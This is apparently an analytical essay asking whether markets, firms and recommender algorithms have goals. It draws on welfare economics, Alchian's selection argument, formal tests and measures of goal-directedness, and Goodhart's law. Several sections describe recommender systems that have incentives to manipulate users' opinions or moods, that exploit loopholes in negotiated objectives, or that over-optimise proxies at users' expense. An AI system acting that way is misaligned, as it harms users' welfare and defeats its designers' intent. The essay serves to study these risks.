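A market has no board or minutes, so it is hard to see where it would keep beliefs or goals. Economists nevertheless have a theorem that seems to give it an objective. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, considers an economy in which nobody has the power to set prices. He assumes that consumers always prefer more to less, with extra units adding less and less to their utility, and that doubling a firm's inputs never more than doubles its output. In equilibrium, consumers buy the best bundle they can afford, firms maximise profit, and supply meets demand for every good with a positive price. Negishi shows that such an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, given the available resources and technology:

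$W = \sum_i \alpha_i U_i(x_i)$

Here $x_i$ is what person $i$ consumes, $U_i$ is that person's utility, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on it. To find the weights, compare a shopper with an imaginary planner. The shopper buys each good $j$ up to the point where

$\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_{ij}} = \lambda_i\, p_j$

where $p_j$ is the price and $\lambda_i$ is the marginal utility of income, meaning how much one more dollar would add to the shopper's utility. The planner, who wants to maximise $W$, gives out each good up to the point where

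$\alpha_i \frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_{ij}} = p_j$

where $p_j$ now measures how much one more unit of the good would add to $W$. The two conditions match if $\alpha_i = 1/\lambda_i$. An extra dollar usually means less to a rich person, so $\lambda_i$ is small and the weight is large. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a person's weight is simply their wealth, as Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes. The paper *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes this as a "one dollar one vote" principle.

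Suppose Ann owns 100 loaves and 50 bottles of wine, and Ben owns the other 50 bottles. Both have utility $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(\text{loaves}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(\text{bottles})$, so each spends half their wealth on each good. There are 100 of each good, so one loaf trades for one bottle. Ann's wealth is worth 150 loaves and Ben's is worth 50. After trading, Ann has 75 loaves and 75 bottles, and Ben has 25 of each. A planner maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, with a weight of ¾ on Ann's and ¼ on Ben's, would choose the same division. Neither Ann nor Ben chose those weights or was trying to maximise that sum.

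This looks like an objective that no member of the market holds, but its weights are worked out to fit people's budgets. In his proof, Negishi starts with arbitrary weights, finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum, and works out the prices that go with it. If a person's allotment costs more than their income, he lowers their weight, and if it costs less, he raises it. He then shows that some set of weights must make everyone's spending equal their income. Someone could change Ben's weight only by changing what Ben owns or what people want. In X's ranking formula, by contrast, the weights are inputs, and changing one changes the feed.

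### Hayek's objection

The economist Friedrich Hayek denied that a market has ends of its own. He distinguished orders that people deliberately construct, such as a firm, from spontaneous orders, such as language, law and money. Liberty Fund's *The Best of the OLL #18* quotes him describing spontaneous orders as "the result of human action" but not of deliberate arrangement. A constructed order serves its maker's purpose. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), Hayek argued that an order nobody made cannot properly be said to have a particular purpose, although people can use it for many purposes of their own. He preferred to call a market order a "catallaxy" rather than an "economy" because "economy" suggested a household or firm with a single set of ends.

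Nobody made the market, but that shows only that nobody gave it a purpose. It could still have goals, since wolves have goals and nobody made them either. Hayek's point that a market serves no single set of ends is stronger, because Ann and Ben can trade without agreeing on what bread and wine are for. Negishi's weighted sum doesn't supply the single ranking that Hayek said was missing, because no buyer or seller consults it and prices respond to shortages and surpluses of particular goods.

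Many outcomes can be described as a maximum or minimum of something. A hanging chain settles into the shape that minimises its potential energy, and few people would say the chain is trying to. In economics, such descriptions are even easier to find. Under Negishi's assumptions, every efficient allocation (one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing) maximises some weighted sum of utilities. If a king divided the bread and wine by decree and left no gains from trade, his division would maximise a weighted sum too. The theorem therefore shows that competitive markets are efficient, which is important, but it doesn't identify a particular outcome that they aim at.

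If a court transfers 50 loaves from Ann to Ben before they trade, each then has wealth of 100 and ends up with 50 loaves and 50 bottles, and the weights become ½ and ½. Nothing pulls the market back towards the old weighted sum, whereas a thermostat brings a room back to the old temperature after someone opens a window.

A market does tend to restore the balance between supply and demand. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek described how users of tin economise when it becomes scarce, without needing to know why. If restoring a state after a disturbance were enough for having a goal, this balance would be a better candidate for the market's goal than Negishi's sum. But we can explain each step of the adjustment by what buyers and sellers want, so on List's test there is still no reason to credit the market with a goal.

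Negishi's result also applies poorly to recommender platforms. A ranking system costs a great deal to build but very little to extend to another user, which violates his assumption about production, and viewers often pay no price. So even if maximising a weighted sum were enough for having a goal, we could not assume that the market for attention maximises such a sum.

### A firm's goals as bargains

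Hayek classed firms as constructed orders, which serve their makers' purposes. But the organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March doubted that a firm has a single purpose. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not", they wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), quoted in Gibbons's *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019). In their view, a firm is a coalition whose members never fully resolve their conflicts. An executive builds a working coalition by offering side payments, which can be money, authority or personal treatment but are often commitments about policy. These commitments specify the firm's goals. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting.

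The same could happen with a feed. Suppose the growth team wants more return visits, the advertising team wants more adverts and the safety team wants fewer reports of harmful posts. They compromise on "raise return visits, show at least one advert for every eight posts, and keep reports below last year's level". This objective is nobody's first choice, but the company now works towards it. YouTube's ordered list of metrics, with caps on how far some may rise, could have come from such a compromise, although it could equally be one executive's plan.

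The teams behind such a bargain know it is a compromise and will reopen it when circumstances change, but once engineers write it into a learning loop, the software has no record of what each side gave up. It will exploit any gap in the wording, for example by raising return visits with upsetting posts that people rarely report. The compromise can then produce results that none of the teams would have agreed to, even though they all agreed to its terms.

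Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, argues that organisations mostly act without reflection and then create problems, threats and opportunities to justify what they did. If he is right, a company's mission statement is poor evidence of what the company was trying to do.

List replies to Cyert and March that members may disagree about a group's direction, even in lasting power struggles, and the group can still be an agent as long as we can't explain what it does without attributing goals to it. Individuals have conflicting desires too, and someone who goes running three times a week may be acting on a compromise between wanting to be fit and wanting to stay in bed. This answers the argument from conflict, but not the worry that the group's bargain is only its members' doing. Staff turnover would be a useful test. If a target shifts whenever a powerful manager leaves,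 the manager's wishes probably explain it, but if it outlasts everyone who negotiated it, and newcomers who dislike it keep working towards it, it makes more sense to attribute it to the company.

### Profit-seeking without anyone seeking profit

List argues, partly from economics, that we cannot do without attributing goals to firms. He says a profit-maximising firm may fit the model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. But the economist Armen Alchian had already shown that much of that model still holds when nobody in the firm is maximising anything.

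*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) begins with the objection that "maximise profits" is useless as advice when the future is uncertain. Each option has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. One option may have a higher average profit but also a greater chance of ruin, so there is no fact about which option maximises profit. Firms survive if they actually make some profit, however it comes about, and disappear if they make losses.

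He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them far-sighted when they were just lucky. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of travel changes, although no traveller has changed course. Plants likewise "grow" to the sunny side of a building without wanting to, because leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster.

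The argument also applies to business. Suppose wages rise and no employer changes the size of their workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. The average amount of labour per machine therefore falls, just as it would if employers had worked out how much labour to cut. An economist can predict this fall without attributing a goal to any firm.

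Long survival is not good evidence of skill or purpose either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by chance alone.

Alchian removed purpose from the model to see how much selection could do by itself, without claiming that real businesses lack it. He then put back imitation, experiment and some foresight. He also did not think selection produces the best possible firm, because a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing.

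His readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the argument. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists credit the paper with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) stress that firms cannot operate as rational profit maximisers, but that economists can still make useful predictions because markets "adopt" the firms that fit them best.

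Two early critics questioned how much selection can do without intent. Edith Penrose argued in 1952 that Alchian had not explained where the competition comes from. Animals compete because they produce more offspring than their surroundings can support, but firms have no birth rate, and people usually start them in the hope of making money. Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that selection works only if firms behave consistently. If a firm decides everything afresh each year, last year's profit is a poor guide to what it will do next. Penrose's objection means that selection still depends on some intent, although wanting to make money is a much weaker aim than maximising profit. Winter's objection matters less for firms that run on habits and rules, as many do.

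Selection can be enough to predict how a whole industry responds to higher wages, without attributing goals to its firms as List does. Predicting what one company will do next week usually does require attributing goals to it, because selection works on populations and over years. Alchian's argument therefore makes the success of economic models weaker evidence that firms have goals, but it doesn't show that a particular company has none.

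The selection inside a recommender's learning loop is more exact than the selection Alchian described. He thought trial and error rarely leads a firm to the best policy, partly because conditions change between trials, so nobody can tell whether a better result came from the new policy or from better conditions. An A/B test largely removes this difficulty because both versions run at the same time. Alchian also compared a firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to come down before it can go any higher. Even with A/B tests, a loop that accepts only immediate improvements can get stuck in the same way.

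Selection could also fill a video site with padded videos even if no creator learned to pad or cared about watch time. Suppose each creator keeps to a fixed style for their own reasons. If the ranking sends most viewers to the styles that hold attention longest, creators with those styles earn enough to continue, and many of the others give up. The company still chose the metric that caused this shift. To find a direction that nobody chose, one would have to look at what has kept the company itself in business, which only required it to make some money.

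## Formal tests of goal pursuit

In Alchian's example, none of the surviving travellers changed course when the petrol was moved to another road, which showed that they had been lucky rather than far-sighted. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) based a formal definition on this kind of check in *Discovering Agents*. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does.

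They contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider. Both are ideal for producing some outcome, but only the firm is an agent.

### Moving the cheese

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so 75% of the time the mouse goes the way it chose, and 25% of the time it slips the other way. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

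An experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. This swaps the two probabilities, so a mouse that is after cheese switches to the left. It should also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

Further experiments separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wanted the right-hand square only for the cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice. If it keeps adjusting, it must want the square for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues prove that a full set of such experiments reveals which variables are decisions and which are goals. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best policy and that the experimenter can alter every causal link in the system.

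The same experiment on a video company might produce different results for different parts of it. If watch time stopped bringing in advertising revenue, a learning loop with watch time as its metric would keep finding ways to raise it, but the managers would presumably notice the lost revenue and change the metric. Watch time would then be an end for the loop and a means for the company, though the test doesn't show who chose the loop's end.

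### The frozen model and the process that trains it

A thermostat fails the adaptation test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that most systems trained by reinforcement learning also fail, because their policies are frozen after training. The training process passes, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

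Like the thermostat, a ranking model generally fails this test between updates. Suppose angry posts, which used to keep people reading, start to drive them away. The model uses each user's recent history, so someone who stops replying to angry posts may see fewer of them. But until engineers retrain the model, it applies the same rule for turning histories into rankings, and still treats signs of interest in angry posts as a reason to show more. A model could pass without retraining if its earlier training had taught it to work out from a user's history that its recommendations now had different effects, and to respond. This may become more common as companies build rankers on language models, which can pick up new patterns from their input.

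Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But a thermostat taken together with its designers also passes the test, because the designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater worked differently. That is no reason to think the thermostat itself is more than a simple device. When the test is applied to a learning loop, it therefore matters how much of the adapting happens without people. At YouTube, where software makes many of the changes, an experimenter could hold fixed the metrics that people chose, change the effects of some type of video, and see whether the loop still adjusts.

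Even if a system clearly passed the test, it would still be hard to tell whether the goal belonged to the system or to the company running it. When Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to a person and a robot that share one utility function, it wrongly identifies them as a single agent. It would presumably do the same with a company and a learning loop that pursue the same metric, so it can only help to distinguish them where their goals differ.

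Splitting a system too finely causes the opposite error. Some reinforcement learners have two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that takes the action the critic rates highest. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will conclude that the system aims to predict accurately, not to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, because the two parts together steer towards reward. X's feed likewise combines a network that predicts with a formula that sorts. Together they favour whatever gets the reactions, even though a sceptic would be right that each part only predicts or sorts.

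### Does a design reward changing the user?

Engineers would like to know before launch whether a recommender has a reason to manipulate people. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a way to check this from a diagram of causes and effects. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if influencing $X$ is a way for it to affect its own utility. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

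$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$

The right-hand side is the system's expected utility given its observations ($o$). The left-hand side is its expected utility if $X$ took the value it would have under some decision $d$, with everything else unchanged. Suppose a user angered by the feed clicks on a post 15% of the time, but would click on the same post 10% of the time if a calmer feed had left them in a better mood. The mood alone changes the click rate, so a system that maximises clicks has an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood.

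Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. In an ordinary recommender, posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the path exists. A diagram can't show how strong the incentive is.

One proposed redesign rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. This removes the incentive to change the user's opinions, because the prediction doesn't depend on the changed opinions. Opinions might still shift as a side effect.

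Kenton and colleagues object that the diagram leaves out how the engineers obtained the click model. Engineers usually train it on past data from users who had already been reading recommended posts. Suppose a conspiracy video gives some viewers a lasting taste for such videos, and they click on ten more over the following month. A model trained on these data may learn that showing the first video to someone without that taste is followed by many clicks. If people became harder to persuade, the data would change, then the click model, and finally the recommender's policy. The policy therefore adapts to how recommendations influence people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that the system may be influencing them in a goal-directed way. The policy doesn't adapt in this way if engineers build the click model by a procedure that keeps this influence out, but the original diagram is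 the same in both cases.

Everitt and colleagues recognised the practical danger, warning that the model must predict whether the original user would click and suggesting training it on posts offered individually. The objection therefore applies more to their diagrams than to their advice. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if the rules governing everything except the decision stay the same when other parts of the system change. A click model that engineers retrain on user logs does not meet that condition.

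Their inference also needs care, because a policy can adapt to an influence in order to avoid it. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug after learning that it makes patients drowsy is adapting in this way. Adaptation shows that the policy depends on the influence, but testing whether the recommender seeks the influence would require checking whether the policy changes to increase it or reduce it.

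### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces a measure of degree, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG quantifies Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal to it helps to predict what it does.

To calculate it, one first needs a prediction of how a system with a given goal would behave. Assuming perfect behaviour would be unfair to clumsy systems, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. At each level they assume as little as possible beyond the goal itself, which means choosing the most random policy that achieves that level. For a single decision, this gives

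$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \dfrac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$

where $s$ is the situation, $d$ is an option and $\beta$ stands for competence. At $\beta = 0$ the policy picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's real choices than a random guess among $n$ options does:

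$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$

In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also picks the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. For a policy that chooses at random, the average is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

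Multiplying every utility by ten leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the units of utility are arbitrary. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect, so a feed would score zero for a goal about the weather even if its choices closely tracked the forecast.

### Watch time or ratings?

In an invented example, a recommender repeatedly chooses between two posts, and 90% of the time it shows the one that the user would watch for longer. It has no information about which post the user would rate higher afterwards. To keep the arithmetic simple, the difference in watch time is the same for every pair, and so is the difference in rating.

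The score for the goal of watch time is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.69 = 0.37. If the system picks the longer-watched post in nine of ten choices, that record is about 40 times as probable under the watch-time hypothesis as under coin-tossing.

The score for user ratings depends on how often the two goals conflict. If the longer-watched post is also the higher-rated one in half of cases, the recommender shows the higher-rated post with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is no better than chance, so the score is 0. If the goals conflict in only 20% of cases, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the score rises to 0.12.

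| Cases in which the goals conflict | Higher-rated post shown | Score for watch time | Score for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 74% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 80% | 26% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Only cases where two goals conflict can distinguish them. Without such cases, the goals predict the same choices and get the same score, no matter how much data there is. For example, a company could truthfully report that its feed shows people the posts they rate highly, even if the feed ignores ratings altogether.

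In the bottom row, the recommender gets its top score for ratings by showing the worse-rated post nine times out of ten. This happens because MEG is unsigned, so a system that reliably does badly by some standard scores as high as one that reliably does well, since either pattern is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, making the score negative when the system does worse than random. This seems essential for recommenders, because critics worry about feeds that work against their users' considered preferences.

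The recommender is identical in every row and only the mix of posts changes, yet the score for ratings varies between 0 and 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, noting that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they end up in different situations. They suggest that the interventions Kenton and colleagues use might help distinguish true goals from spurious ones, because a true goal should still predict behaviour after circumstances change.

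It is also hard to separate ends from means with MEG. If the ranking affects revenue only through watch time, and any utility function over each quantity is allowed, MacDermott and colleagues' results imply that a feed will score at least as high for watch time as for revenue, whichever the company cares about. To tell which one is the end, someone would have to break the link between watch time and revenue, similar to what was done in the experiment with random cheese.

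### Every fixed rule is optimal for something

A measure of this type risks attributing goals to every system. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the single best policy for some combination of environment and success condition. A feed that always shows the newest posts first is deterministic, so it is uniquely optimal for some goal, such as "show the newest post first". McGregor and colleagues doubt that agents can be distinguished from non-agents, even in principle, by whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

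*Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes one such method. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes it as calculating the probability that "agent" is a better description of a system than "device". The method compares how well the system's behaviour fits the pursuit of a goal with how well it fits a mere mechanism. It gives simpler goals a higher prior probability, so a contrived goal that merely restates the behaviour does little to raise the probability of "agent". Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small grid worlds. Kenton and colleagues add that it uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify a rock in a pipe as an agent. It also works poorly when a system has very few possible behaviours, because the behaviour is then as short to describe as any goal.

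MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by letting the analyst choose which outcomes a goal may concern, and leaving out the system's own actions. This rules out "show the newest post first" as a goal but allows "keep the user watching". The result then depends on which outcomes the analyst chooses. A feed strongly directed at something the analyst didn't think to measure may get a low score, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not necessarily mean there is no goal. Kenton and colleagues' test has a similar weakness. If the real goal is missing from the list of variables, their procedure treats whatever leads directly to it as the goal, so an analyst who leaves out revenue could conclude that the company wants watch time for its own sake.

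### Objections to measuring goals at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system.

One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. For a feed, the goal might be watch time, watch time this week, or watch time among people who see adverts. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows this difficulty even in a toy world. They trained policies to reach a goal region on a grid and enlarged the region from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell as the region grew, because more policies would have reached it. But the score stayed high when they searched over many possible goals, because the policies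 headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone.

This is a serious problem for naming a system's one true goal, but it matters less when comparing two stated goals. If watch time and ratings conflict in thousands of cases and the feed shows the post with the higher watch time in 90% of them, ratings are a poor explanation of its behaviour at any sensible level of detail. Finding out whether the feed optimises for this week's watch time or this year's would need a separate test, on posts that raise one and lower the other.

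Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these models usually describe a single agent in a passive environment. In their example, two mice want the same cheese. If one walks away from it, the other can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and what each should do depends on what it thinks the other is thinking. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. This objection is especially strong for platforms, where creators and the ranking keep adapting to each other. An analyst can treat creators as fixed when studying a day's recommendations, but hardly when studying a year's.

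Another approach is to look for goals inside the system. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned a language model with two kinds of training signal, a sparse one that depended on a few words of each text and one that depended on every word. They then trained a classifier to tell the resulting models apart from their internal activity, and it worked reasonably well on a second dataset. They regard training on a sparse signal as closer to having a distant goal, which is debatable. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. They conclude that different networks can realise the same goal in too many ways. But failure with raw weights is little evidence that a classifier would fail with internal activity, so neither result settles whether one could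 find a goal inside a large ranking model.

Defenders of measurement can accept much of this. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies that the measure makes the analyst's interpretation explicit, because a score refers to stated candidate objectives. Two people who disagree about YouTube can at least agree on a list of outcomes, run the same calculation and get the same answer. Clark also concedes that a high score shows only that some objective fits the behaviour, not that the objective is the system's own. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat the measures as "another tool in the toolbox" if researchers state their assumptions up front and use them in suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "measure". Clark's concession matters more to whether a recommender's goal is its own, since MEG would give the same score to a feed that pursued watch time because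 its owners asked for it and to one that had drifted into pursuing it by itself.

### What a test on a real platform would need

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which experiments on behaviour can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the agent must maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to those environments. A recommender that errs in one case out of ten does not meet these assumptions. Comparing two stated goals is less demanding, but it still requires data that platforms rarely share.

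For each recommendation, the analyst would need to know which posts the system could have shown, which one it did show, and what information it had about the user. The analyst would also need to know how long the user would have watched each post and how they would have rated it. Ordinary logs can't supply this, because they contain no reactions to posts that users never saw. The platform would have to show some posts at random and ask users to rate a sample of them. MacDermott and colleagues say that observational data are not enough for their measure, which requires being able to run different policies in the environment.

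The sample needs many pairs of posts in which watch time and ratings conflict. If they favour different posts in 20% of pairs, 1,000 rated pairs yield about 200 useful ones. If the feed truly picks the post favoured by watch time in 90% of such conflicts, 200 pairs would be enough to estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. It would also help to know whether the system could have picked the higher-rated posts if that had been its goal, since a feed with no access to ratings may do badly on them because it lacks the information. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a newer method by Everitt and others that first estimates what a system is capable of and then measures how fully it uses that ability.

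The adaptation test also needs control over the learning loop. A platform could take two random groups of users and, for one of them, change what follows an angry video, for example by switching off autoplay so that the video no longer leads to a long session. Engineers would then train a separate ranking model on each group's data, with the same metric and no manual corrections, and compare how often the two models recommend angry videos. If the loop promoted angry videos as a means of increasing watch time, the model for the changed group should replace them with something else that prolongs sessions. To test for an incentive to change users, the analyst would also need the history of the click model's training data, including what the platform had already recommended to the people in it. After years of use, a platform may have few users whose preferences its feed has not already shaped.

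## What strong optimisation does to a proxy objective

Platforms rarely share the data that formal tests need, so arguments about recommenders often start from a more visible pattern, in which a metric goes up while users become less happy with the service. The metric may have been a poor measure of what people wanted, with strong optimisation exposing the difference. This explanation is simpler than concluding that the system has its own agenda.

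In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### An invented example

Suppose a platform can choose the amount of optimisation, $x$, to apply to its feed. Each unit adds one unit of usefulness and one unit of compulsion, the pull to keep watching after one would rather stop. Both keep people watching, so watch time is $2x$. Each unit of usefulness gives the user one unit of benefit. A little compulsion does almost no harm, but a lot makes people lose sleep, so we set the harm at $x^2/10$. The user's net benefit is then $x - x^2/10$.

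| Optimisation ($x$) | Watch time | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 24 | −2.4 |

Benefit peaks at $x = 5$ and falls to zero at $x = 10$, but the watch-time figures alone don't reveal either point. Increasing $x$ from 2 to 3 or from 8 to 9 raises watch time by 2, but the first change raises benefit by 0.5 and the second lowers it by 0.7. An A/B test that measured only watch time would show the same gain for both changes.

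Early data would also be reassuring, because when $x$ is small, the squared term hardly matters and benefit is close to half of watch time. An analyst who assumed that this ratio would hold would predict a benefit of 12 at $x = 12$.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The invented example is a case of extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the analyst's formula was only a good approximation near the starting point, as here, or because the world works differently at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

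Regressional Goodhart is milder. Suppose a platform ranks new videos by the ratings of their first ten viewers. Each score is the video's true quality plus some luck:

$M = G + \text{noise}$

The videos at the top will tend to be both good and lucky. If quality and luck are normally distributed and vary equally, a video that scores 10 points above average has an expected quality only 5 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are partly right, because the platform can correct for luck by expecting 5 points instead of 10, but it still can't tell which videos were lucky. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. That seems fair, since a higher score is still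 a sign of higher quality.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the proxy and so breaks its link to the goal. For example, people who love an app tend to open it every day, so daily visits are a reasonable sign of satisfaction. If the company sends everyone a notification each morning, daily visits rise without anyone loving the app more.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. For example, creators may pad their videos because the ranking rewards watch time. A propagandist may notice that the ranking rewards replies and word a message to provoke them. The platform then spreads the message, although it never offered the propagandist anything. In both cases a person, rather than the recommender, is steering towards the unwanted result.

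The harm from optimising a proxy depends partly on the size of its rare, extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Suppose watch time overstates the value of most videos by a few minutes, but of a handful by many hours. A search through millions of videos for the highest watch time will find that handful.

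### Objectives that leave something out

In the invented example, harm eventually outweighs usefulness because the formula was written that way. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when something like this has to happen. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these features. The machine then raises that objective as far as the resource limits allow.

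They illustrate the model with a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100:

$s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \leq 100$

The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Suppose these start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below zero. Utility, the sum of all four, starts at 16. As the machine raises revenue and engagement quality at the expense of the other two, utility climbs to 20, when all four features equal 5. But the objective doesn't include diversity or well-being, so the machine keeps going until they reach zero and revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each. The objective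 has then risen from 2 to 14.1, while utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two main results about such objectives. If the process settles down, every feature that the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value. And under two conditions, utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever features the designers leave out. The first condition is that for every level of utility $u$, the set of states

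$\{s : C(s) \leq 0 \text{ and } U(s) \geq u\}$

is compact, where $C$ expresses the resource limits and $U$ is the person's utility. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. It can hold because each further gain in a feature is worth less, or costs more of something else. The second condition is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

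The second condition is the main reason a loss becomes a disaster. In the numerical example, diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, so utility drops only from 16 to 14.1. The first condition matters too. If the designers could always swap one unit of well-being for one unit of revenue, and valued the two equally, the machine could keep swapping them without doing any harm. So the theorem doesn't imply that every incomplete objective ends badly. If users notice that a feed is making them miserable, they can also leave it, which limits how far it can reduce their welfare.

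One remedy is to stop the machine from changing the features its objective omits. Another is to let people replace the objective at intervals, each time naming the features they care about most. The second works if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. YouTube's staff can revise their metrics, but its software agents work quickly, and some harms to users may take months to show.

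The proof does not require the machine to want anything beyond the objective people gave it. The result would be the same if a diligent employee raised the two numbers by hand.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple model in which the proxy's only error is a modest reward for reaching an intermediate step. After reaching the real goal, the system must spend a long time in an ordinary state. A system that maximises its average reward therefore stays at the intermediate step permanently.

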